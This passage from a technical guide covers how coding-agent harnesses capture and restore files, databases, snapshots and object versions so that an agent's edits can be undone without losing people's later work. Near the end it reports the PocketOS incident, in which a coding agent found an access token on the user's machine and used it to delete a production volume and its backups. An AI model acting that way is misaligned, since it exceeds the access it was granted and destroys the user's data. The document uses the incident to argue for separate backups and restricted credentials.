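2. It notes the temporary file's name in its undo log.
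3. It exchanges the two names. `prices.csv` is now the new version, and the temporary name belongs to whichever file was at `prices.csv` at the moment of the exchange.
4. It compares that old file with the version that the agent read.

If the colleague saved a price of 45 just before step 3, the old file contains 45. The before-image is correct, and the comparison in step 4 shows that the agent has overwritten an edit it never saw. An ordinary rename also replaces a file in one step, but it removes the old file's name, so the content is lost unless the file has another name. The exchange keeps both versions on disk throughout, so a crash can't destroy the old one. But after a crash, the harness has to check which version has which name before it continues, because a second exchange would put the old version back.

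The exchange requires both files to exist, so it can't create a new file. For that, a related option, RENAME_NOREPLACE, makes the rename fail if somebody else has created the file first. Both names must be on the same mounted filesystem, which has to support the exchange. The harness also has to write out the whole new version, even if only one line of a large file changes. If `prices.csv` is a symbolic link, the exchange moves the link, not the file it points to. Other hard links still point to the old file. The Linux manual's *exch(1)* describes a command that does the exchange from a shell, but `sed -i`, build scripts and other programs don't use it. The method therefore protects only edits that the harness makes itself.

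Programs that already have the file open cause the most trouble. After the rename, they stay connected to the old file under its new, temporary name. Suppose a stock-keeping program opened `prices.csv` before the exchange and writes 45 into it a second later. The 45 goes into the saved copy, so the before-image changes after the harness saved it, while everyone who opens `prices.csv` sees the agent's 35. With a log file, every later line from the program would end up in the saved copy until the program reopened the file.

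Some editors avoid this because they close the file after reading it and later save by name. For files that a running program keeps open, such as logs and database files, the harness shouldn't use the exchange. It needs to stop the program first or make the change through the program's own interface.

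## Can the saved state be put back after later changes?

A restore is itself a write, so it can destroy data just as the agent's write can. Suppose the harness correctly saves a shop's `policy.md` before an agent rewrites the returns section. The next morning, a colleague adds a section on deliveries. The user then notices a mistake in the agent's text and restores the saved file. This fixes the returns section but deletes the section on deliveries, which was added after the file was saved.

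In Roo Code, another coding agent, a restore is a hard reset that overwrites any unsaved changes in the workspace, according to Roo Code's *Checkpoints*. The checkpoints don't include edits that people make outside a Roo Code task, so a restore may erase the only copy of that work. Roo Code asks for confirmation before a restore that also removes messages from the conversation, but not before one that affects only files.

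In Claude Code, a rewind deletes files the agent created and restores files it modified to their earlier content. Anthropic describes no check for later edits, so anyone who has since added to one of those files should assume a rewind will remove the additions.

Users can also trigger a restore without meaning to. In the code editor Zed, editing an old message to the agent used to restore the project's checkpoint from that point. Irwin changed this in *Only reject agent actions, don't restore checkpoint on revert* because it could discard a surprising amount of work. Editing a message now reverses only the agent edits the user hasn't accepted, and the full restore has its own button.

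### How the size of the capture affects the damage

Suppose a product costs 40 and its listed weight is 500 g. An agent lowers the price to 35. A colleague then corrects the weight to 450 g, and a customer places an order. When the user undoes the agent's change, the result depends on how much the harness saved and puts back:

| What the harness restores | Price | Weight | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
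| The whole database | 40 | 500 g (wrong) | Lost |
| The product's row | 40 | 500 g (wrong) | Kept |
| The price field | 40 | 450 g | Kept |

The harness can restore less than it saved. If it saved the whole row but also recorded that the agent changed only the price, it can write back the price and leave the weight unchanged.

*EvoUndo*, a study of agents that modify their own harness, used 300 tasks to test whether an agent's change can be undone after a later change. In each task, the agent changed its harness, another valid change followed, and the researchers tried to undo only the agent's change. An undo succeeded if it reversed the agent's change, kept the later one and altered nothing else. In one version of the test, the later change was to a different part of the harness, such as the prompt instead of the list of tools. In the other, it was to a different entry in the same part,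 such as another item in the same list.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part | Average storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1,165 bytes |
| Old values of the affected parts | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 (53%) | 178 bytes |
| Recovery program written by a model | 243 of 300 (81%) | 131 of 300 (44%) | 394 bytes |

The zeros follow from the design of the test, because restoring a full snapshot always removes the later change. The 53 percent is more informative. The failures probably happened because the harness saved some lists as a single value. If a list held A and B, the agent inserted X, and somebody later added C, putting back "A, B" removes C as well as X.

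The recovery programs never succeeded on a task where the smaller snapshot failed, and they took up more than twice the space. However, all the state in this test was in memory and easy to copy exactly, which favors snapshots.

#### Undoing a creation

Deleting a new file or table to undo its creation is unsafe once somebody has added data to it. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in an SQLite database, added a row, and then undid the creation by dropping the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the new row was gone.

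Zed had the same problem with files. If an agent created a file and the user added lines to it, rejecting the agent's changes deleted the whole file. Syvokon fixed this in *agent: Rejecting agent changes shouldn't discard user edits*. With the fix, Zed deletes the file only if both its text and its version are unchanged since the agent's edit. Otherwise Zed keeps everything, because it has no easy way to separate the two sets of edits. Syvokon concedes that this is confusing, since the user selects "Reject" and the agent's text stays.

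An undo can reverse the wrong change if it identifies its target by position. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a contributor made a Git commit after the agent's. The documented undo removes the latest commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The undo should first check that the agent's commit is still the latest. With that check, it stopped and the contributor's commit stayed on the branch.

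### How Hermes protects later edits

Hermes compares hashes to avoid overwriting a person's work. Nous Research describes the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Whenever one of Hermes's file tools writes a file, Hermes records a hash of the new content.
2. When the user requests a rollback, Hermes checks that the chosen checkpoint exists.
3. It takes a snapshot of the current state, so that the user can undo the rollback.
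4. It compares each file with the recorded hash. If they match, it puts back the old version. If not, it skips the file and lists it for the user.
5. It removes the last turn of the conversation, so that the agent's context matches the restored files.

In the earlier example, `policy.md` no longer matches the hash from the agent's write, so Hermes leaves it alone. This keeps both the section on deliveries and the agent's mistake. The user can override the check with `--all`.

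The snapshot in step 3 is useful even if the decision in step 4 is wrong, because it contains whatever the rollback overwrites. Hermes limits the number of checkpoints, so adding this snapshot could cause the checkpoint the user chose to be deleted. To avoid losing it before the rollback, Hermes restores the files before it deletes old checkpoints.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has moved to a similar rule. In an earlier version of its guide, GitHub warned that rewinding would revert manual edits and delete any file created since the snapshot. After a rewind, Copilot also deleted the snapshot it had used and all later ones, which made a mistaken rewind hard to reverse. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that rewinding now preserves later edits. According to the current guide, Copilot skips files that no longer match what it last wrote, but the same page still includes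 the old warning, which contradicts this.

#### Edits that the hash check misses

Hermes automatically does a full restore if it has no recorded hashes for a project, which can happen when the agent has used only shell commands there. A user who rolls back a bad `sed -i` may then lose their own later edits, even without typing `--all`. It would be safer for Hermes to ask first. Until it does, the user can preview the changes with `/rollback diff`.

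The check can also miss an edit made between two agent writes. Suppose the agent rewrites `policy.md` on Monday, the colleague adds the deliveries section on Tuesday, and the agent fixes a typo on Wednesday. The file now matches the hash of Wednesday's write, so under Hermes's rule, a rollback to Monday's checkpoint would replace the file. The colleague's section would then remain only in the snapshots.

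A harness can detect this by also comparing the hash of each before-image with the hash of the agent's previous write. Wednesday's before-image contains the deliveries section, so its hash doesn't match the one from Monday's write, which shows that somebody else edited the file in between.

#### A file changed and changed back

Suppose the colleague replaces the agent's paragraph on returns, then decides the agent's wording was better and puts it back exactly. The hash matches again, so Hermes restores the old file. The colleague loses no text, because the restore overwrites only what the agent wrote. But it also undoes the colleague's deliberate choice to keep the agent's version, which Hermes can't detect from the hash.

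Zed's check on newly created files would detect a change that was later reversed, because it compares the file's version as well as its text. For ordinary text, comparing the content is usually enough, especially with a snapshot to fall back on. A version token is safer for something like a price or an approval, because other people may have acted on the value before it was changed back.

#### A later file that depends on the restored one

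Suppose an agent renames a function in `prices.py` from `get_price` to `fetch_price`. The next day, a developer writes `invoice.py`, which calls `fetch_price`. When the user rolls back, Hermes restores `prices.py`, because its hash matches, and leaves `invoice.py` alone, because Hermes never wrote it. Hermes has followed its rule for both files, but `invoice.py` now calls a function that doesn't exist.

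*Baseline* (2025), a design for versioning data by its operations, defines undoing a past operation as producing what "would have happened" without it, with all later operations still applied. By that standard, `invoice.py` should now call `get_price`, but no saved copy does because nobody ever wrote that version.

The same problem can arise with a single number. Suppose the agent lowers a price from 40 to 35, and a colleague then raises it by 3, to 38. Without the agent's change, the price would be 43. If the colleague had instead set the price directly to 38, it would be 38 with or without the agent's change. The harness can't tell which of these happened from the saved values, 40 and 35. In *Baseline*, undoing a write has no effect if a later write went to the same place, so the price would stay at 38. That is a reasonable default, but somebody should check the price.

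For code, the practical remedy is to run the project's tests after the restore. If the tests fail, the user can repair the later file or return to the snapshot taken before the restore.

### Refusing, merging or asking

When something has changed since the agent's write, the harness can refuse to restore it, merge the changes, or ask the user. These options require different saved data:

| Response | What it needs besides the before-image | Later edit elsewhere in the file | Later edit to the same line |
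|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite anyway | Nothing | Lost | Lost |
| Refuse | A hash of the after-state | Kept, but so is the agent's mistake | Kept, but so is the agent's mistake |
| Merge | The whole after-state | Kept, and the mistake goes | The harness has to stop or ask |
| Ask the user | Nothing | The user decides | The user decides |

The after-state is the content immediately after the agent's write.

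**Refusing** takes the least storage. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, however large the file. For a small value such as a price, the harness can save the after-state itself and make the restore a conditional write:

`UPDATE products SET price = 40 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 35;`

This also prevents another write from happening between the check and the restore. Waghmare and Sufi tested such conditional updates in SQLite. The updates restored the old value when nothing else had changed or when only another row had. If the same row had changed, they matched no rows and left the later value in place.

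Refusing to restore a whole file because it has changed often blocks more than it should. If the colleague corrects one comma in `policy.md`, Hermes won't undo the agent's mistake anywhere in the file. An automatic formatter that runs after the agent's write can also block the undo.

**Merging** can remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's. A three-way merge compares the before-image, the after-state and the current file. For a small settings file, it works like this:

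| Line | Before-image | After-state | Current file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Delivery | 3 days | 3 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Discount | None | 10% | 15% | Conflict |

The merge restores the price to 40 because only the agent changed it, and keeps the delivery time at 5 days because only the colleague changed it. Both changed the discount, so somebody has to decide what it should be. Without the after-state, the harness could detect that the price and delivery time both differ from the before-image, but not who changed which.

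In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in all four files where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits were on the same line, it left all four files unchanged. The tests used small text files. A text merge doesn't work on images or compressed archives, and it wouldn't detect that `invoice.py` depends on `prices.py`.

Saving the after-state as well as the before-image at most doubles the storage. The shop's product records would need up to 120 MB instead of 60 MB. They would need less if the agent changes the same record repeatedly, because one write's after-state can also serve as the next write's before-image.

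The harness should save exactly what it wrote. If it instead makes the copy by reading the file a minute later, the copy may include a colleague's edit. A merge that restores the old state would then treat that edit as the agent's and remove it.

**Asking the user** requires only the before-image, which the harness can compare with the current file. Roo Code and Hermes both offer this comparison. But it mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, and in a long file the user may not remember who wrote what. If the harness also saved the after-state, it could show the two sets of changes separately.

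Without at least a hash, the harness also can't detect whether anything has changed since the agent's write, so it has to prompt the user every time. The code editor VS Code requires confirmation before any checkpoint restore, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. Users who see the same prompt before every restore may stop reading it. In some sessions, VS Code also lets the user keep or undo each of the agent's edits separately. This works best soon after the edit, before other people have built on it.

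For text files and database rows, a harness should save the state after the agent's write as well as the state before it. When restoring, it should merge the old state with later changes where it can and ask the user only about conflicts. For files too large to store twice, it can keep a hash of the file as the agent left it, and refuse to restore the file if it has changed since, unless the user insists. In either case, it should save the current state before it restores anything.

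## How do copy-on-write filesystems make capture cheap?

A copy-on-write filesystem can keep the old and new versions of a file while storing their shared parts only once. Saving a copy of a 4 GB file therefore takes a fraction of a second and uses almost no extra space until somebody changes the file.

A filesystem divides each file into blocks, often of 4 KiB, and keeps a list of where they are on the disk. Suppose a price list, `prices.csv`, fills the blocks at positions 10, 11 and 12. Saving and then changing it works like this:

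1. Before the agent's write, the filesystem makes a second list with the same three positions. This list is the saved copy, and it contains no data of its own.
2. The agent changes a price in the middle block.
3. The filesystem writes the changed block to a free position, 57, and leaves position 11 as it was.
4. The list for the current file is now 10, 57, 12. The saved list is still 10, 11, 12.
5. When the harness deletes the saved copy, the filesystem frees position 11, because no list refers to it any more.

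The old price stayed at position 11, so the harness never had to read or copy it. Capturing it also didn't require predicting which block the agent would change.

A snapshot of a whole volume works the same way. The lists of blocks form a tree, and the snapshot needs only a new root that points to the existing branches. *Subvolumes*, a page about the Linux copy-on-write filesystem Btrfs, describes this step as instantaneous. However, the filesystem first has to write recent changes from memory to disk, which can take time.

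### Clones, snapshots and layers

Storage systems apply the idea to different units, and some of them copy more than others.

| Method | Where it is available | What it saves | What happens at the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File clone, or reflink | XFS, Btrfs, APFS | One file | The new block goes elsewhere |
| Volume snapshot | ZFS, Btrfs | Every file in the volume | The new block goes elsewhere |
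| Block-device snapshot | LVM | Every block in the volume | LVM copies the old block elsewhere, then overwrites it |
| Layers | overlayfs | Every file under the top layer | Overlayfs copies the whole file, unless it can clone it |

On Linux, `cp --reflink=always` clones a file. In an example from Oracle, cloning a virtual machine disk image of at least 7.5 GiB on XFS took 0.02 seconds. APFS, the filesystem that Macs use, also supports clones. File clones suit editing tools, where the file to be changed is known before the write.

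Arch Linux's *FICLONE(2const)*, the manual page for the Linux call that makes clones, states that the copy is consistent even if another program is writing to the file, so the harness doesn't need to lock the file to clone it. But a colleague can still save the file between the clone and the agent's write, and the before-image would then be wrong. To prevent this, the harness can clone `prices.csv` to a temporary file, edit the clone, and then exchange the two names with RENAME_EXCHANGE, as described earlier. Because the temporary file starts as a clone, the harness no longer has to write out a whole new file to change one line.

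A clone shares blocks with the original, so both must be on the same filesystem. Ctrl blog's *Which file systems support file cloning* lists ext4, the default on many Linux systems, as not supporting clones. With `--reflink=auto`, `cp` makes an ordinary copy if it can't make a clone. A harness that uses this option on ext4 gets a correct before-image but saves no time or disk space.

A volume snapshot includes files that don't appear in any tool call, such as those a build script changes, but it excludes anything outside the volume. On Btrfs, one subvolume can sit inside another as a folder. A snapshot of the outer subvolume contains an empty folder in its place, so a harness that takes only the outer snapshot can't restore the inner subvolume's files.

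LVM, Linux's volume manager, works underneath an ordinary filesystem such as ext4. That filesystem overwrites blocks in place, so LVM has to copy the old data first, to an area that the administrator reserves for each snapshot. *Device-mapper snapshot support*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example of a 1 GB volume with a 100 MB snapshot area. If an agent overwrites more than about 100 MB of that volume, the area fills up and Linux disables the snapshot. The user would then be unable to use it to undo a large mistake.

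Overlayfs, which Flowsh uses for trial runs, copies the whole file to its writable top layer as soon as a program opens it for writing, even if the program then changes nothing (Brown, *Overlay Filesystem*). BranchFS, a filesystem for agents that try several solutions in parallel, also copies whole files. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, accept this because agents mostly edit small and medium-sized files. BranchFS copies nothing until the first change, so creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds however much data the underlying filesystem holds.

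### The 4 GB file again

In the earlier example, an agent made 100 edits of 4 KiB each to a 4 GB file, and saving the whole file before every edit took 400 GB. With 4 KiB blocks, a copy-on-write filesystem keeps one old block per edit, or 400 KiB in total. ZFS stores large files in records of up to 128 KiB by default, so it keeps a whole old record for each 4 KiB edit.

| How the harness saves the file before each edit | Extra space for 100 edits |
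|---|---|
| Clone or snapshot, 4 KiB blocks | About 400 KiB |
| Snapshot, 128 KiB records | About 12.5 MiB |
| New overlayfs layer, with clones | About 400 KiB |
| New overlayfs layer, without clones | 400 GB |

Metadata adds somewhat to these figures, as does any edit that crosses a block boundary. File size hardly affects them. Lokier (2009), in *fs*, quotes Mason, who started Btrfs, as saying that a one-block write to a cloned 1 TB file takes up one new block.

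The harness could save space by taking one snapshot before the first edit instead of one before every edit, but only if some edits change the same block. If 100 edits all change the same 4 KiB block, a single snapshot keeps one old copy of it, while 100 snapshots keep 100. If each edit changes a different block, both approaches keep 400 KiB of old data, and the 100 snapshots let the user undo each edit separately.

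These savings also require the program to overwrite the file in place. Many editors, and `sed -i`, write a complete new file and give it the old name. The new file then shares no blocks with the old one, so the snapshot keeps all 4 GB. Disk images and database files suit copy-on-write better, because the programs that use them normally overwrite only the blocks that change.

### Adding layers while programs are running

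DeltaBox, the fast sandbox built by Dong and colleagues, uses a modified overlayfs for its files. A layered filesystem can take a snapshot just by freezing the top layer and putting an empty one above it. But standard overlayfs fixes its layers when Linux mounts the filesystem, so the harness has to unmount it to change them. It can't do that while the agent's programs have files open, and restarting the agent's process to close those files took 0.4 to 17 seconds in Dong and colleagues' tests.

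DeltaBox's version can change the layers while files are open:

1. It makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it.
2. It raises a generation number for the whole filesystem.
3. When a program next uses a file that it already had open, the kernel compares the file's generation with the current one.
4. If the numbers differ, the kernel looks up the file in the new set of layers. The program can go on reading the frozen version. If it writes, the kernel first copies the file to the new top layer and then changes that copy.
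5. Once no open file depends on the old set of layers, the kernel discards its record of that set. The frozen files stay.

Step 4 protects the saved version from programs that keep files open. In the earlier example, a stock-keeping program held `prices.csv` open during a name exchange and then wrote into the saved copy. In DeltaBox, that write would go to the new layer.

To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox selects the layers from when the snapshot was taken and adds an empty one on top. If a program still has a file open that existed only in the abandoned layers, the program can keep using a private, unnamed copy, but the file doesn't reappear in its folder.

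DeltaBox took 0.07 milliseconds to freeze the files for each snapshot and 0.19 to switch back. A comparison system that used the copying program rsync took 143 milliseconds to save the files and 334 to restore them. A complete DeltaBox snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds, including 8.87 to duplicate the agent's process.

The saving is so large because agents change very little at each step. On coding tasks, a step changed about 0.005 percent of the sandbox's file data on average, or 100 kilobytes in a 2 GB sandbox. It also changed 12.2 percent of the process's memory.

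#### How much an edit writes to disk

Adding a layer takes almost no time, but overlayfs still copies a file the first time the agent edits it in that layer. DeltaBox therefore keeps its layers on XFS with clones enabled, so that only changed blocks need new space. Dong and colleagues replayed agents' edits and measured all the data written to the disk, including the filesystem's own records.

| Size of the edited file | ext4 | XFS with clones |
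|---|---|---|
| 1–8 KiB | 136 KiB per edit | 27 KiB per edit |
| 128–256 KiB | 320.5 KiB per edit | 174 KiB per edit |

For the small files, most of the gain comes from XFS itself, which writes less metadata than ext4. Cloning saves little on a file that fits in one or two blocks. For the larger files, most of the gain comes from sharing blocks.

In another test, each edit overwrote exactly 4 KiB. The amount written grew with file size on ext4 and on XFS without clones, but stayed constant with clones. The agents' real edits to larger files still wrote 174 KiB each, probably because inserting a line shifts the text after it, changing the later blocks too. A harness that saves only source code will gain little from clones, which are far more useful for datasets and local databases.

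#### Comparison with other ways to save a sandbox

Dong and colleagues also compare several common methods. The ranges in this table are rough, and the single figures are averages they measured on coding tasks. A Git worktree is an extra working copy of a Git project, Docker's commit command saves a container's files as a new image, and Firecracker runs small virtual machines.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running processes |
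|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Copy of the directory | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
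| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |

If the user only wants files back, a Btrfs snapshot is fast enough for most agents and doesn't require a modified overlayfs. DeltaBox's speed is more useful when an agent searches for a solution by repeatedly returning to earlier states. Planarian, which uses ZFS, also restores files quickly. Guo and colleagues found its rollback 67 times as fast as restoring a full snapshot in a test with 8 GB of file changes, and 4 times as fast in a test with 8 GB of process memory.

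### The costs of keeping snapshots

A new snapshot takes up almost no space, but it holds more old data as the current files change. If the agent deletes the 4 GB file, the disk gains no free space, because the snapshot still refers to every block.

A volume snapshot also holds old data from programs unrelated to the agent. If a database on the same volume overwrites 10 GB a day, a week of daily snapshots can hold up to 70 GB, even if the agent changed only one line. When ZFS or Btrfs runs out of space, programs can no longer write to the volume.

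Deleting a snapshot may not free much space, because other snapshots may refer to the same blocks. Btrfs also doesn't free the space immediately. It removes the snapshot's directory first and then cleans up its data in the background, which takes longer when many blocks are shared.

#### Scattered files

Copy-on-write can also scatter a file's blocks across the disk. The Eclectic Light Company's *COW and clones* (2023) explains that this slows a hard disk, whose heads have to move between the pieces. The 100 edits could split the 4 GB file into as many as 201 pieces. At about 10 milliseconds per move, that would add about 2 seconds to the roughly 25 it takes to read the file in one piece. A solid-state drive has no heads to move, so the effect is much smaller.

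A busy database can scatter a file's blocks far more than 100 edits would, because it may overwrite thousands of blocks a minute. Btrfs lets users turn off copy-on-write for such a file. The file can still be cloned, but according to Btrfs' *Reflink*, the clone must have the same setting. In the message that Lokier quotes, Mason explains that Btrfs still writes changes to new blocks when a clone shares the old ones. The before-image is therefore safe with copy-on-write turned off, but the file can still become scattered if the harness keeps cloning it.

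#### Slower reads and writes

LVM slows down the first write to each block after a snapshot, because it has to read the old block and store it elsewhere. It also saves the old data separately for each snapshot, so keeping several snapshots adds more writes. ZFS avoids this extra copy. A reader commenting on Percona's website points out that ZFS writes every change to a new place anyway, so it only has to keep the old block instead of discarding it.

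Layers can slow down file access even when no copying is needed. Zhong and colleagues, who built the YoloFS filesystem, measured the speed of reading and writing a 1 GB file in small pieces, relative to plain ext4.

| Test | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in order, file already in memory | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Read at random, file already in memory | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Write in order | −2% | −15% | −85% |
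| Write at random | −1% | −12% | −84% |

BranchFS is slow partly because it runs as an ordinary program, so requests have to leave the kernel and come back. OverlayFS was within 1 percent of ext4's speed when the file had to come from the disk, because the disk took most of the time.

In a more realistic test, Zhong and colleagues built the Linux kernel and then repeatedly changed, rebuilt and committed it. The work took 18 percent longer with OverlayFS than with YoloFS. YoloFS matched ext4's time except for the 3.5 seconds it spent at the end applying changes to more than 100,000 files.

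#### More layers to search

Each OverlayFS snapshot adds a layer, and the system may have to search all the layers to find a file. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, creating files and reading unchanged ones became slower as snapshots accumulated. OverlayFS failed at around 50 snapshots because the list of layers was too long for Linux's mount command. A newer Linux interface can add layers one at a time and may avoid that limit.

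DeltaBox also searches more slowly as layers accumulate, but it never had more than 15 layers in Dong and colleagues' coding tasks. It adds a layer only if files have changed. An agent that works for days could accumulate hundreds of layers unless the harness merges or deletes old ones, and overlayfs allows at most 500.

YoloFS avoids the search by keeping one map of where every changed file currently is, so ordinary reads stay fast however many snapshots there are. Taking a snapshot only adds a marker to a log of changes. To go back to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the log up to that marker and builds a new map.

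#### Unrelated files in a rollback

Rolling back a volume reverses every change on it. According to the Btrfs documentation, restoring the system's main volume also restores old log files and databases. An administrator can put `/var/log` in a separate subvolume so that the log of what the agent did survives the rollback, but has to do this before the mistake happens.

ZFS's rollback also discards changes made after the snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them or return to them if the rollback was a mistake. On any of these systems, the harness can copy only the damaged file from the snapshot without rolling back the volume. It can then use the checks and merges from the previous section to protect later edits.

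### Snapshots of running programs

A snapshot contains whatever was on the disk at one moment, which is what a sudden power cut would have left. Storage engineers call such a copy crash-consistent. It doesn't contain data that a program held only in memory. If a script was halfway through writing `prices.csv`, the snapshot contains only part of the file.

Most databases can repair themselves after a power cut, so they can usually recover from a snapshot too. But the snapshot must include all the files that the repair needs. SQLite saves old pages in a journal, a separate file next to the database, and deletes it when the transaction commits. Suppose the harness saves `shop.db` in the middle of a transaction:

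- A volume snapshot contains both the half-changed database and the journal. When a program opens the restored database, SQLite uses the journal to put back the old pages.
- A clone of `shop.db` alone may contain a mixture of old and new pages, with no journal to repair it.
- Cloning the two files one after the other isn't safe either, because the transaction may commit in between and SQLite may delete the journal before the harness gets to it.

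In *How do automatic backups ensure data integrity?*, a developer considering a move to the hosting company Railway asks whether a volume backup of a running MySQL server might capture partial writes. It might, but MySQL's usual storage engine can repair them from its log. The backup should normally work if the data and log are on the same volume. If they are on separate volumes and their snapshots are taken at different times, the log may not match the data.

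The safest approach is to pause the program, or have it finish its writes, before taking the snapshot. A harness that saves the state between tool calls partly achieves this, because the agent's own commands have normally finished by then, but background programs may still be writing. For an important database, its own backup tool is better than a snapshot because it is designed to produce a consistent copy while the server runs.

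### Saving files and memory together

If the harness also restores running processes, their memory has to match the files. Suppose an agent lowers a price in `prices.csv` from 40 to 35 and then loads the file into a Python session. Restoring only the file brings back 40 on disk, but the session still has 35 in memory and will write it back to the file the next time it saves the table. Restoring only the session creates the opposite mismatch, because the session returns to its state before the edit while the file still contains 35.

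DeltaBox therefore saves the two together, during the wait for the model's reply:

1. The agent's process finishes its action and waits for the next command. It has no half-written files.
2. DeltaBox duplicates the process and freezes the top file layer. The process is still waiting, so both copies belong to the same moment.
3. DeltaBox lists the snapshot as available only when both parts are ready. If the system crashes earlier, it may leave unused pieces behind but not an incomplete snapshot that somebody could restore.

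To restore, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers, and starts a copy of the saved process. The copy receives no commands until the right files are in place. This protection covers only the task's repository. If the process has read a settings file elsewhere in the virtual machine, the restored process may not match that file's current contents.

An experiment by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, suggests that saving only some of the state can hurt an agent's results. The agent tried to solve a set of terminal tasks by returning to promising earlier states. A baseline agent, which started each task from scratch 20 times, solved under 30 percent of the tasks in more than two hours. The first agent did about as well as the baseline with Docker, which saved only the files, and worse with a system that saved files and process memory but not the terminal session.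 With Waypoint, DAPLab's own system, which saves all three, it matched the baseline's success rate in under 10 minutes and later exceeded it.

Losing the terminal session, including its current folder and settings, confused the agent. But the system that lost it also took longer to save each state, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the lost session.

### Snapshots that disappear with the volume

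A snapshot shares its blocks with the live data, so a disk fault in a shared block damages both versions. Deleting the volume usually deletes its snapshots too. Railway's *Backups* describes copy-on-write backups of this kind and warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

In April 2026, an agent deleted both at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, and its database was on Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the production volume. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although a deletion made on its website could be undone for 48 hours.

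PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent had deleted the database "and all volume-level backups" (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026). Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and pointed out that the backups were on the same volume as the live data (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, 2026). OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

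Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to PocketOS, but Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays deleting backups too.

A harness can use snapshots on the same volume for quick undo, but important data also needs a copy elsewhere. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that stores backups independently of the volume. The first backup transfers all the data and later ones only the changes, so backing up the 4 GB file daily would transfer 4 GB once and very little after that. Railway can also send a PostgreSQL database's log to separate storage, which lets the user restore the database to a moment between two snapshots. The agent must not have access to credentials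 that can delete these copies. At PocketOS, one token in a local file gave the agent enough access to delete the volume.

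## What does object versioning save, and what does it cost?

Cloud applications often keep product photos, exports and datasets in an object store such as Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage or Azure Blob Storage. An object is a file stored under a name, called its key, in a container called a bucket. To change an object, a program normally uploads a complete new one under the same key. S3 discards the old one by default, but keeps it as an earlier version if the bucket has object versioning switched on.

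### One key through an overwrite, a deletion and a restoration

Suppose `prices.csv` is in a versioned S3 bucket and lists a product's price as 40. S3 gives every version of the file an ID. Real IDs are long strings, but this example uses letters.

| Step | Versions in the bucket, newest first | What an ordinary read returns |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague uploads the file | A (40) | 40 |
| An agent overwrites it | B (35), A (40) | 35 |
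| The agent deletes it | C (delete marker), B (35), A (40) | Error 404, "Not Found" |
| The harness copies A to the same key | D (40), C (delete marker), B (35), A (40) | 40 |

S3 handles the deletion by adding a delete marker, a placeholder that makes the object look absent, without removing any data. According to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*, a program can still read A or B by giving that version's ID. To reverse only the deletion, the harness can delete the marker, which makes B the current version again.

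AWS's *Restoring previous versions* also describes a riskier method, which is to permanently delete every version newer than the one you want. If a colleague has uploaded a price of 45 since the agent's write, the page's sample Python code deletes that version along with the agent's. The S3 website offers only this method for restoring an old version in place. A harness should copy the old version instead. The copy takes up more storage, but every version survives, so the user can reverse the restore.

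### What happens to the race

In the earlier race, the harness saved a price of 40, but a colleague raised it to 45 before the agent wrote 35. With versioning, the harness doesn't read anything beforehand. The bucket holds 40, 45 and 35 in that order, and the version just before the agent's is the one the agent replaced. Even if several writes arrive at once, S3 stores all of them, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*.

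Versioning also avoids the delay of capturing the old state before each write. Downloading a 4 GB object at 10 MB a second would take almost seven minutes.

The agent can still overwrite a price it has never seen, because versioning doesn't reject outdated writes. Preventing that takes a conditional write.

The harness still needs a log. S3's reply to an upload contains the ID of the new version, not of the one it replaced, so the harness should do the following:

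1. When the agent reads the object, record the ID of the version it read.
2. After the agent's upload, record the key and the new version's ID.
3. List the key's versions and record the one just below the agent's. AWS's *Amazon S3 FAQs* says that such lists reflect a write immediately.
4. Compare that version with the one from step 1. If they differ, the agent has overwritten somebody else's edit.
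5. Before a restore, check that the agent's version is still the newest.

If the reply to the upload gets lost, the old content is safe, but the harness has no record of which version is the agent's. The harness can make that version identifiable by putting its own identifier in the object's metadata with each upload. If it retries the upload, the key may have two versions from the agent, and the version to restore is the one just before the earlier of these.

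Changing an object's tags in S3 doesn't create a version, so the harness has to read and save the old tags itself. The same is true of metadata in Google Cloud Storage, but changing metadata in Azure does create a version.

#### Shell commands on a mounted bucket

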